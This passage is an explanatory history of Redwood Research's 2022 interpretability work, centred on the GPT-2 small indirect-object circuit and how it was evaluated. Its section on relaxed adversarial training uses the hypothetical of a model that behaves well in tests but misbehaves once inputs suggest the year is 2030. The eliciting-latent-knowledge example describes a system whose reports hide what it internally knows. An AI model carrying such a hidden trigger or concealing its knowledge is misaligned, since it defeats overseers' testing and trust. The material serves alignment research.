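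Redwood also gave weight to the opinion of Paul Christiano, a respected theorist, who thought interpretability was a reasonable thing for Redwood to work on and had some initial ideas for projects. But he was on Redwood's board, and staff from his Alignment Research Center (ARC) often worked in the same office as Redwood's, so his support was not an outside check on Redwood's judgement.

The remaining reason was personal. Shlegeris thought of himself as mathematical and good at conceptual work, and he expected interpretability to suit him better than it would suit most people in AI safety. He later regretted giving this so much weight.

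Shlegeris's emphasis was different in 2022. *Taking pleasure in being wrong*, an interview published that June (Greenberg, 2022), introduces him as the leader of Redwood's interpretability research. In it, he argues that some kinds of safety work will be in heavy demand "at the end", when developers are about to deploy very powerful systems. His two examples are interpretability and red teaming, the deliberate search for a model's worst behaviour. He thought that people should start practising both because developers would need to do so much of them. He also thought that theoretical work had to finish earlier to be useful.

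This argument covers both of Redwood's teams, and nothing in it suggests that one was replacing the other. However, Shlegeris says he had only recently come to think of Redwood's work this way, so the argument may have played no part in the decision.

Greenberg also asked him why he had chosen the kind of research he did over theory. He answered that it was mostly a matter of personal fit, or the team's. This sounds like the reason he gave in 2026, but the question was about practical work in general, not interpretability. Elsewhere in the interview he says that machine learning is mostly a problem of execution, since experiments are slow and fiddly and the ideas are often obvious. If he already believed this in late 2021, a talent for inventing mathematical concepts was a strange reason to choose a machine learning project. He may have changed his mind between then and the interview, or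 he may have thought interpretability was an exception.

### Relaxed adversarial training

Interpretability also had a direct use in Redwood's existing work. Relaxed adversarial training needs someone to judge from a model's internals how it would behave on inputs that nobody can produce.

Besides the hash with 80 zeros, Redwood gave the example of a model that misbehaves when it sees a Bitcoin blockchain (a public record of transactions that is very costly to extend) long enough to suggest that the year is 2030. Redwood called the description of such an input a pseudo-input. If α is the description, and the probabilities refer to the inputs that the model will meet in use, then

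P(failure) ≥ P(α) × P(failure | α).

Suppose one input in 1,000 contains such a blockchain from 2030 on, and the model nearly always misbehaves on those inputs. The model will then fail at least about once in 1,000 uses, even though it has never failed in a test. Relaxed adversarial training would adjust the model's weights to lower this estimated failure rate.

The hard part is estimating P(failure | α) without an example of α to run. An inspector might find the components that would detect a 2030 blockchain, set them by hand to the values they would take if one were present, and observe the model's output. This is like activation patching, except that the inserted values do not come from a real run of the model.

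The method could go wrong in two ways. The inspector might put the model into a state that no real input can produce, and training would penalise it for a failure that could never happen. Or the inspector might have misunderstood the components, in which case the model could pass the inspection and still misbehave in 2030. The method therefore depends on the inspector having an accurate account of what is going on inside the model, and someone needs a way to check that account. Researchers face much the same problem when they claim that a circuit explains a behaviour.

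ARC wanted a formal solution to this problem. A mathematical proof that a large network never fails is far out of reach, and random tests miss rare failures. ARC looked for a method between proof and random testing, which it called heuristic arguments or heuristic explanations. Researchers would assume by default that quantities are independent, and revise that assumption whenever someone points out a connection. ARC published a long account of this in November 2022.

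For example, suppose that a network causes a catastrophe only when two internal conditions hold at once, and that each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, both hold on one input in a trillion, and a billion uses will probably pass without a catastrophe. But if someone examines the weights and notices that both conditions depend on the same feature of the input, so that they always occur together, the estimate rises to one in a million, or about 1,000 catastrophes in a billion uses. ARC hoped for a general procedure that would turn observations like this into the right revised estimate, which is roughly what relaxed adversarial training needs, but it did not have one.

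Ryan Greenblatt's first research project at Redwood was the theory of relaxed adversarial training. He had come to Berkeley to help with the December 2021 bootcamp and stayed on. By his own account, he worked for a while without touching a machine learning model, the theory "didn't go anywhere", and he moved to interpretability. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall thinking that winter that ARC might make enough theoretical progress within a few months to give them a good solution to alignment. Redwood saw its job as making other people's ideas work in practice, so it would have been natural for it to prepare for that.

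Even so, Shlegeris does not include relaxed adversarial training among his reasons for the split. When Ziegler described the interpretability team to AXRP in August 2022, he connected it mainly with a different problem, which ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge. In ARC's standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the system can correctly predict that the camera will show a diamond, even while its internals represent the diamond as gone. The problem is to get the system to report that the diamond is gone. Finding where the network keeps track of the diamond would help a researcher do this.

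Ziegler regarded this as a matter of oversight, which means judging whether what an AI system does is good. His own team worked on avoiding rare catastrophes, the other half of Christiano's division of alignment. Interpretability could in principle help with both. By August, Redwood's two teams had begun to exchange work. Ziegler's team had adversarially trained some simple models on toy tasks, and the interpretability team had examined them and found things that suggested new attacks. Ziegler called these results very preliminary.

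### How the work moved during 2022

All of Redwood's growing technical staff worked on the classifier project for about its first six months. After that, Shlegeris and Greenblatt say, four people worked on it until it ended. Since the project began in August 2021, most of the staff must have left it around February 2022, three months before Redwood published the results. By August 2022, Redwood had about 12 technical staff and some interns. Ziegler led the adversarial training team, and Shlegeris led interpretability.

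The interpretability team worked on several projects at once, some in toy models and some in real language models. Greenblatt studied how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". Shlegeris urged Kevin (Rowan) Wang to find a larger circuit than anyone had found before, which resulted in the work on indirect object identification. In parallel with ARC, Redwood also tried to define what it means for an explanation to represent a model accurately, and this led to causal scrubbing.

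Only one of the six research projects listed on Redwood's website in March 2023 was about adversarial training. The others were the indirect object circuit, causal scrubbing, and three smaller projects.

One of them compared people with language models at predicting the next token of a text, the task the models are trained on. Redwood measured how often people's first guess was right and, in a separate experiment, how well they judged the probabilities of different continuations. People did worse than even fairly small models on both measures. This was discouraging for interpretability, because researchers trying to explain a model's predictions may have to explain knowledge of text that no person has.

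Another project was about polysemanticity, the tendency of a single neuron to respond to several unrelated things. Redwood suggested thinking of a network's dimensions as a limited supply of space that features of the input compete for. If wᵢ is the vector that a simple model uses to represent feature i, then the feature's capacity is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² ÷ Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all the features, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, meaning a whole dimension to itself. Two features represented by the same vector, with no others in the way, have a capacity of ½ each. Redwood found that the best arrangement for such a model is usually to give the most important features a dimension each, make less important ones share, and leave out the least important altogether. On this view, polysemantic neurons are a result of the model using limited space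 efficiently.

The last of the three was a short correction to the Anthropic paper. Olah's group had described one-layer attention-only models as collections of simple rules, including skip-trigrams, which have the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, raise the score of C by a fixed amount". Redwood pointed out that a one-layer model is not equivalent to any set of such rules, because how much attention a head gives one token depends on the other tokens in the text.

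Suppose a head working at token B gives A a weight of 3 and B itself a weight of 1, then divides each weight by the total. A receives 3/4 of the attention. If the text also contains a token D with a weight of 12, A's share falls to 3/16, and its effect on the score of C falls to a quarter of its previous size. A skip-trigram would add the same amount to that score in both cases. So even in the simplest transformers, a researcher cannot determine the effect of one word without knowing which other words are present.

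## How GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and proposed a role for each group of heads. As far as they knew, their study was the largest attempt yet to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output.

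Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy and Buck Shlegeris did the work at Redwood with Jacob Steinhardt, who was also at the University of California, Berkeley. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery* lists Wang as a freshman at Harvard. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that Shlegeris told Wang to "find the biggest circuit ever."

The team chose GPT-2 small as a compromise. It was much smaller than the best models of 2022, but it is a complete language model, with MLP layers and many unrelated behaviours that could complicate the analysis. A toy model would have been easier to explain completely, but the team wanted to learn what makes larger models difficult to interpret, and whether detailed interpretability of real language models was hopeless.

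The researchers chose the task because a simple procedure solves it: list the names in the sentence, drop any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. They expected a task with separate steps to use separate parts of the network, unlike a prediction that depends on many weak associations. They called this approach "streetlight interpretability" because they were looking where the light was good. They warned that behaviours picked this way are probably easier to explain than most, so success in explaining them is weak evidence about behaviours chosen for their importance.

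### The sentences and the score

Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, filled at random with common places and objects and with English first names from a list of 100. Each name, place and object was a single token. Every template came in two versions, one with the recipient named first ("Mary and John") and one with the giver named first ("John and Mary"), so a model that always picked the first name would be right only half the time.

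The researchers also needed sentences with the same grammar but no right answer, so they used three different names, as in "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". Because no name appears twice, the procedure cannot choose between Alice and Peter.

To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over these comparison sentences, using only those from the same template to preserve information about the grammar. In an earlier version of the project, they had averaged over the ordinary sentences instead, and ablating the heads that detect repeated names had seemed to do little damage. Every ordinary sentence repeats a name, so the average still contained the information that some name was repeated, though not which one, and the ablated heads were still passing on part of the answer.

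The score for each sentence was the logit difference, the logit of the recipient's name minus the logit of the giver's. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the recipient's name the higher logit 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes the recipient's name about 35 times as probable as the giver's.

The recipient's average probability was only 49%, because other words can also follow. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, gives the probabilities for a similar sentence about John, Mary and a bottle of milk: 70% for "Mary", 4.7% for "the", 4.5% for "John" and 4.1% for "them". The logit difference compares only the two names, so "the" and "them" don't affect it. It can still reflect a general preference for one name. For example, GPT-2 small's last step adds about 1 to the logit of "John"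 relative to "Mary" whatever the sentence. Averaging over sentences in which each name is sometimes the answer cancels out such preferences.

### One sentence, position by position

To follow the circuit, it helps to know how a head decides where to attend. At every position, the head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. When it works at a given position, with query q, the share of its attention that goes to position s is

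a(s) = exp(q·kₛ) ÷ Σₜ exp(q·kₜ),

where kₛ is the key at s and the sum runs over that position and all earlier ones. (This leaves out a constant scaling factor.) The head then adds up the values in these proportions and writes the result to the residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine where information comes from, and the values determine what the head copies.

Information in GPT-2 only moves forward through the text, so at the first "John" the model cannot represent that the name will come up again. The repeat is hard to detect at the final "to" because, according to TransformerLens, a head that gives 0.3 of its attention to each of two "John" tokens produces the same output as one that gives 0.6 to a single "John". It is easier to detect at the second "John", where a head only has to find an earlier copy of the current token.

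The circuit starts at "went", the word after the first "John". Previous token heads at this position attend to "John" and record in the residual stream at "went" that "John" came just before.

At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is repeated and where the earlier copy is. Induction heads produce a similar signal indirectly. Their query at the second "John" matches the key at "went" because of the record that the previous token heads left there. In other texts, an induction head would use this match to predict that "went" comes next again, but in this circuit, later heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John".

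The remaining steps happen at the final "to", where the model predicts the next word. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and copy the signal from there. Their output changes the queries of the name mover heads so that they match "John" less well. As a result, the name movers attend mostly to "Mary", and they raise the score of whichever name they attend to.

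As an invented example, suppose that without the S-inhibition heads, a name mover's query would match "Mary" and the two "John" tokens equally, giving each a third of the attention. If the S-inhibition heads lowered the dot product for both "John" tokens by 2, the weights would be in the ratio e² : 1 : 1, and "Mary" would receive 79%. A modest change to a query can therefore shift most of the attention to one name.

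The table lists all 26 heads with their positions in the example sentence. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Records the preceding word |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals the repeat and its position |
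| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Signals the repeat and its position |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Varies | Makes up for missing name movers |

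### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching can show that a head matters, but not which later heads its influence passes through. The team therefore developed path patching, which measures the effect of a head (the sender) through one chosen connection. At the other end of the connection is a receiver, which may be the query, key or value input of some later heads, or the final residual stream from which the model computes its logits. The method works as follows:

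1. Run the model on an ordinary sentence and on its comparison sentence with three unrelated names, and save the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the ordinary sentence again. Give the sender its output from the comparison sentence, and hold every other head at its saved output from the ordinary sentence. Record the input that the receiver would get.
3. Run the ordinary sentence a last time, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Everything after the receiver recomputes as usual.
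4. Compare the logit difference with that of the intact model, and average the change over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Suppose head A adds 1 to the logit difference directly, and its output also causes head B to add 2. If both effects disappear on the comparison sentence, activation patching of A lowers the logit difference by 3. Path patching from A to the final residual stream lowers it by 1, because step 2 holds B fixed. If A affects B only through B's query, path patching from A to that query lowers the logit difference by 2, because A's direct contribution stays in place during the last run.

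Step 2 does not hold the MLP layers fixed, so a "direct" connection between two heads can pass through any MLP layers between them. Path patching does not separate these routes.

### Working back from the output

Wang and colleagues started with the final residual stream as the receiver and tried each head as the sender. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference a lot, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

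Several observations suggested that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy names. On average, 0.59 of their attention went to the recipient. The more they attended to a name, the more their output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. The researchers also calculated what each head would write if it attended only to one name. They took the residual stream at the name after the first MLP layer, passed it through the head's value and output weights, and checked whether the name was among the five tokens with the highest resulting scores. It was in more than 95% of cases for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is the strongest evidence for any of the classes of heads, because the calculation uses the heads' weights and does not depend on where they attend in the chosen sentences.

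The researchers then asked what causes the name movers to attend to "Mary". The key at "Mary" was unlikely to help, because no name has been repeated by that point in the sentence. They therefore took the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four heads with a marked effect, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four together shifted the name movers' attention from the recipient towards the first mention of the giver, so the team called them S-inhibition heads. On average, these heads gave 0.51 of their attention to the second "John".

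The output of the S-inhibition heads could indicate either that "John" is the name to avoid or that a certain position is. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers replaced this output with the heads' output on altered sentences. The sentences below show each alteration to the Mary and John example, but the results are averages over the dataset.

| Sentence that supplies the S-inhibition output | Repeated name | Position of its first mention | Logit difference |
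|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, John gave | Same | Same | 3.55 |
| Anna and Peter …, Peter gave | Unrelated | Same | 2.45 |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | Swapped | Same | 1.77 |
| John and Mary …, John gave | Same | Swapped | −0.99 |
| Peter and Anna …, Peter gave | Unrelated | Swapped | −1.96 |
| Mary and John …, Mary gave | Swapped | Swapped | −3.16 |

Swapping the position was enough to make the model prefer "John", even though the S-inhibition output came from a sentence in which John was still the giver. Swapping only the name left the preference for "Mary" in place. Wang and colleagues fitted the results with a simple sum,

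logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99n,

where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and n is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the swapped one. The average error is about 0.3. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself. The model keeps track of the repeated name mainly by where it first appeared.

The position is probably relative, such as the distance between the two mentions of John. When the researchers patched in S-inhibition output from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the mentions, the average logit difference hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56). They regarded this as limited evidence.

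The S-inhibition heads hardly attend to the first "John", so they have to get its position from other heads. Path patching into their values at the second "John" pointed to heads 0.1 and 3.0, which attend to the first "John", and heads 5.5 and 6.9, which attend to "went". To check that these heads supply the position, the researchers replaced their outputs with those from sentences in which the position was altered. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads in the same way. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

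The researchers then found the previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, by path patching into the induction heads' keys at "went". They found the other three heads in these classes, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, by patching the keys of the S-inhibition heads. These three had less focused attention, and the researchers called them "fuzzy" members of their classes. Head 5.8 put less than 0.1 of its attention on "went".

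The researchers also tested the heads on text without grammar or names. They repeated a sequence of 100 random tokens once and measured where each head attended. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the preceding token more strongly than any others in the model. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after the earlier copy, and they also raised that token's score. These heads therefore behave as their class names describe even outside sentences about people giving things to each other. Head 0.10 did not behave like a duplicate token head in this test, though it attended to earlier copies of names in ordinary text.

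### Heads that lower the right answer

The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names much as the name movers do, but lower the score of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues repeated the copying test with the sign of the output reversed, the name was among the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues speculated that the model learns heads that oppose its own correct answer because they make it less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong. In training, a language model's loss is −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose only two words are possible and the model gives one of them 99%. If the other word comes next, the loss is 4.6. Giving the favoured word 90% instead lowers that loss to 2.3, and raises the loss when the favoured word is right only from 0.01 to 0.11. The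 more cautious prediction has a lower average loss if the favoured word is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later found evidence for a version of this idea in head 10.7. They found that in text generally, the head lowers the score of a word that earlier layers predict if the word has appeared before. They call this copy suppression.

### Heads that take over when others are missing

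Every main class contains several heads, so the team checked whether it had missed any by removing all three name movers at once. If no other heads supplied the name, the model should have lost its preference for "Mary", but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

When the researchers repeated the path patching after removing the name movers, some heads that had barely affected the output before now raised the recipient's score substantially. The negative name movers lowered it less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it. Copy suppression would explain part of this change, because a head that suppresses names already copied to the output has less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

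The team selected eight of the heads with the largest effects after the removal and called them backup name movers. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, while 11.2 favours the first "John". Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". According to the paper's main text, it copies the name, but according to the appendix, it writes negatively. The researchers did not study these differences closely.

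They guessed, but had not tested, that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Whatever its cause, the compensation is a serious problem for ablation. A researcher who removed the name movers and looked only at the logit difference would conclude that they hardly matter, when in the intact model they are the main direct source of the answer.

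The size of the circuit also depends partly on the cutoff chosen for backup heads. Wang and colleagues kept the eight heads that were in no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they described as arbitrary. The preprint of *Interpretability in the Wild* lists 26 heads by number, in seven classes. The abstracts for the 2022 workshop and the ICLR 2023 conference both give 28 heads in seven classes, but neither lists the heads or explains the difference. A slightly different cutoff for backup heads could explain it, as could a change to another class.

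The 26 heads are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, or 1.1% by Wang and colleagues' other measure, which counts a head separately at each position in the sentence. A model trained only for this task may need far fewer heads. Adhikari reports in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* that one layer with two heads can solve a symbolic version perfectly. The size of the circuit in GPT-2 small therefore probably depends more on how that model learned the task than on the task itself.

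### Using the circuit to fool the model

If the model predicts the name that appears only once, repeating that name should cause errors. The researchers tested this by inserting a short sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the giver hands something over. Both names then appear twice, but a human reader still expects "Mary".

The model preferred the giver in 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of the original sentences, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. As a control, the researchers mentioned John in the extra sentence instead of Mary. The model then made the mistake only 0.4% of the time, so simply adding a sentence was not the cause. One member of the team thought of the attack in about an hour.

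Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit. Their explanation also does not fully account for the result. A procedure that drops every repeated name would have no names left in these passages, yet the model still chose correctly about three quarters of the time. They noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but they did not work out how the model then settles on an answer.

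### What the circuit left out

The explanation describes what information moves between heads, but for most classes of head it does not explain how the weights produce that movement. Wang and colleagues did not know what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or exactly how the model represents the position of the first "John". They had not examined the weights to check how duplicate token heads recognise a matching token, and said they had run out of time for some of these tests.

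Nearly all the results were also averages over the whole dataset. The logit difference varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of about 40%, and the team had no good explanation for this. The team suspected that different templates use somewhat different circuits and that it had found the one most active across all of them. The model may also have components that respond to the meaning of the words, for example by taking into account that "a dog" is a plausible ending to a sentence about giving someone a bone.

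The largest omission was the MLP layers. The team focused on attention heads because the task requires moving information between positions, and only attention heads do that. It left the MLP layers running in all of its main experiments, so the 26-head circuit also includes twelve unexplained MLP layers.

Separate ablations showed that the MLP layers matter. Removing the first reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model assigned the giver's name a higher probability than the recipient's. Removing any one of the other eleven did little harm, but removing all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. These layers may compensate for one another's removal, as the name movers and their backups do, or each may contribute so little that removing it alone has little effect. The experiments could not distinguish these possibilities.

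MLP layers may contribute more to the task in other models. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda shared a list of open problems from Conmy, who had noticed that a version of GPT-Neo about the size of GPT-2 small performs the task through a combination of MLP layers. The team also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of these did not attend to either name.

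## Three tests for the indirect object circuit

An explanation of a few attention heads can be correct and still leave out most of what a model does. The name movers in GPT-2 small copy names, but the model does almost as well without them because other heads take over. Wang and colleagues therefore set out faithfulness, completeness and minimality as three criteria for judging their list of 26 heads.

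### Running the circuit alone

All three criteria require running the circuit without the rest of the model's heads. The researchers did this by mean ablation, replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the comparison sentences, which each had three different names. They treated each position in the sentence separately, so a head in the circuit kept its real output only where the circuit uses it. Head 9.9, a name mover, ran normally at the final "to", and its output was replaced by its average everywhere else. The MLP layers ran as usual.

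The researchers replaced the outputs with averages because zero, though simpler, is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may rely on a head's usual output as a constant. When they tried zero, the results were noisy. An average keeps whatever is the same in all the comparison sentences. If a head always signals that a name should come next, its average keeps that signal, but the information about which name mostly cancels out. The 26 heads therefore only had to determine which of the two names to favor, because the averages already indicated that the sentence needs a name.

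### The three criteria

Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. The score F(C) is the average logit difference over the task sentences when the circuit runs alone:

F(C) = E[logit of the recipient's name − logit of the giver's name].

F(M) is the same average for the intact model, and C∖K means the circuit with a further set of heads, K, removed.

Faithfulness means that the circuit performs about as well as the model, so this gap should be small:

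faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|.

A circuit that does the task much better than the model also fails, because it is supposed to explain the model.

Completeness means that the circuit and the model stay close when the same heads are removed from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, this should be small:

incompleteness score = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|.

Minimality means that every head in the circuit matters. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which this is large:

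minimality score = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|.

In other words, once K is gone, removing v as well should make a clear difference.

An invented model with four heads shows why faithfulness is not enough. Head P adds 3 to the logit difference. Head Q is a backup that adds 2 when P is missing and nothing otherwise. Head R always adds 1, and head T never adds anything. A researcher who has noticed only P and R proposes them as the circuit.

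| Heads removed from both (K) | F of the circuit {P, R} | F of the model | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| P | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| P and R | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful because leaving out Q makes no difference while P is present. Removing P from both the model and the circuit reveals the omission, since only the model can still use Q.

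Adding Q to the circuit makes it complete. Removing Q alone from this larger circuit doesn't change F, but if P has already been removed, removing Q lowers F from 3 to 1, so Q passes the minimality test. Removing T doesn't affect F for any choice of K, so T doesn't belong in the circuit. Every backup head would fail the test if other heads could not be removed first.

### A smaller circuit with a better score

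The faithfulness gap for the 26 heads was 0.46 and the model's own score, F(M), was 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. This figure may not be very stable, because the appendix on minimality gives the full circuit's score as 2.62, which would be 74%. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

For comparison, the researchers tested a smaller circuit they called naive. It had the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads, but no backup or negative name movers. It had half as many heads as the full circuit and a smaller faithfulness gap, 0.1, so it would have looked better to anyone measuring only faithfulness.

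The missing negative name movers probably explain much of this. They lower the score of the right name, so leaving them out raises F and can offset the loss of useful heads. The naive circuit did much worse on completeness. When the researchers removed random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, from both the model and the naive circuit, the model kept far more of its performance.

### The search for missing heads

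A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. The researchers tried ten random sets and each class of heads, and the full circuit had small incompleteness scores on all of them. They then searched for sets with larger scores. Starting with nothing removed, they drew ten heads at random from those left in the circuit, removed the one with the largest effect, and repeated this.

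The search found sets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference (the same percentage as the faithfulness figure, by coincidence). The two runs being compared differ only in what lies outside the circuit, so for some choices of K, the omitted heads mattered nearly as much as all the task performance the team set out to explain. The naive circuit's worst scores were about as large, so the 13 extra heads had improved the circuit in typical cases but made little difference in the worst ones.

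Even 3.09 may be an underestimate. The paper's text describes the search as maximising the incompleteness score, but the printed algorithm picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score. If the team ran the algorithm as printed, a search that maximised the gap between circuit and model might have found sets with a larger gap.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the circuit failed their hardest tests. They could not say what was missing, because the sets the search found mixed heads from several classes. One set contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Variengien, a co-author, later guessed that the circuit was among the best small sets of paths for describing how the model does the task, but that many more paths matter and have no short description. If he is right, adding a few more heads would not have fixed the problem.

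### How much each head matters

Every head passed the minimality test, though some only just. These are five of the results:

| Head | Class | Removed first | F before | F after | Change as a share of F(M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | Other duplicate token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | Other S-inhibition heads | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 9.9 | Name mover | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
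| 9.6 | Name mover | Other name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | Name movers and negative name movers | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Removing head 9.6 raised the score, which still counts because the formula ignores the direction of the change. The test is also lenient because it needs only one set K that makes a head look important, and the researchers were free to look for it. To show that head 5.9 matters, for instance, they first removed the two negative name movers. Head 9.0 had an effect of 1% under the most favourable conditions they found, which is weak evidence that the model needs it.

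Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, described a more basic problem with the minimality test. In their example, one component does the whole task, and two others always output 1 and −1, which cancel. Setting either of these two to zero ruins the result, so both pass the test. But removing both leaves a smaller circuit that works just as well. They concluded that researchers should test removing groups of components as well as single ones.

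Mean ablation would avoid this case because it leaves constant outputs in place. But the same thing could happen if one head raised the score of the right name and another lowered it by the same amount. Name movers and negative name movers partly cancel in this way.

Niels and Iván also questioned whether a circuit should have to include every backup head, and saw arguments on both sides. Heads that do almost nothing until others fail could be left out if the goal is only to explain how the intact model reaches its answer. But someone who wants to delete a behaviour by removing heads has to know about the backups, or the behaviour may survive. The completeness criterion is consistent with the second argument, since it requires the circuit to include the backup heads.

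### Predicting the model's mistakes

In the adversarial examples, a second mention of the recipient often led GPT-2 small to choose the giver. The researchers ran the intact model, so the result does not depend on any method of ablating heads. The passages also differed from the sentences the team had used to build and score its circuit.

The extra mention of the recipient lowered the average probability of the recipient's name from 49% to 36%. In the control passages, which mention the giver again instead, that probability rose to 59%. This fits the claim that the model relies on repetition, since another mention of the giver makes the repetition easier to detect.

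However, the result is much stronger evidence for the rule of dropping repeated names than for the list of heads, since different heads implementing that rule would have produced the same kind of mistake.

The team left a more direct test, running the circuit alone on these passages, for later work. When Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran it, the circuit did better than the model, probably because it includes duplicate token heads only at the second "John". At the second "Mary", these heads give their average output, so they cannot signal that her name is repeated too, which removes part of what causes the model's errors.

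### Choices behind the scores

The scores depend on which sentences supply the averages, as the team had learned when it earlier tried the ordinary task sentences. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that reasonable-looking changes to other parts of the method could raise the 87% score above 100%.

F pools task sentences from all 15 templates and both name orders, so it cannot show whether the model handles them in the same way. The team already suspected that the model handles them differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence that a model completed correctly, and found that the circuits grouped by sentence format. When the recipient's name came second, as in "John and Mary", the model marked it as the second item in a pair. A single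 circuit for all the sentences may therefore combine several different ones.

F is also an average, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 1 and 6. Both average 3.5, so the circuit counts as perfectly faithful even though it is off by 5 on each sentence.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether the circuit chooses the same name as the model on individual sentences. With mean ablation, the circuit matched GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit gave the right answer. The model errs so rarely that these cases hardly affect F.

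The researchers then looked for omitted heads that would reproduce the errors. They added 63 combinations of a head and a position, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong. The share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the other sentences fell by less than half a percentage point. Heads outside the original circuit therefore help cause most of these errors.

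Some of the added heads changed the name movers' keys, which Wang and colleagues had not expected to matter much. The marking of names that come second in a pair is another reason to think the keys matter.

Whether a circuit should reproduce the model's errors depends on its purpose. The team wanted to explain how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object, so occasional interference from other heads could reasonably count as noise. But Redwood's first project was about rare failures, which an average score hides. A circuit that gives the right answer where the model goes wrong would do little to explain such a failure.

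The scores also do not test the roles the researchers assigned to the heads or the connections between heads. Swapping the names "S-inhibition" and "induction" in the description of the circuit would leave F the same for every set K. Miller and colleagues point out that the team described a circuit made of particular connections but evaluated it by ablating whole heads. While the 26 heads are running, each can affect any later one, including by routes that the explanation leaves out. The evidence for the roles and connections comes from the path patching and the separate experiments on each class of head.

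## Causal scrubbing as a way to turn a hypothesis into a test

In December 2022, eight Redwood researchers published a series of posts on causal scrubbing, a method for testing a hypothesis about which of a model's components matter and what roles they play. Researchers work out which activations should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true, swap them at random, and check whether the model still performs as well.

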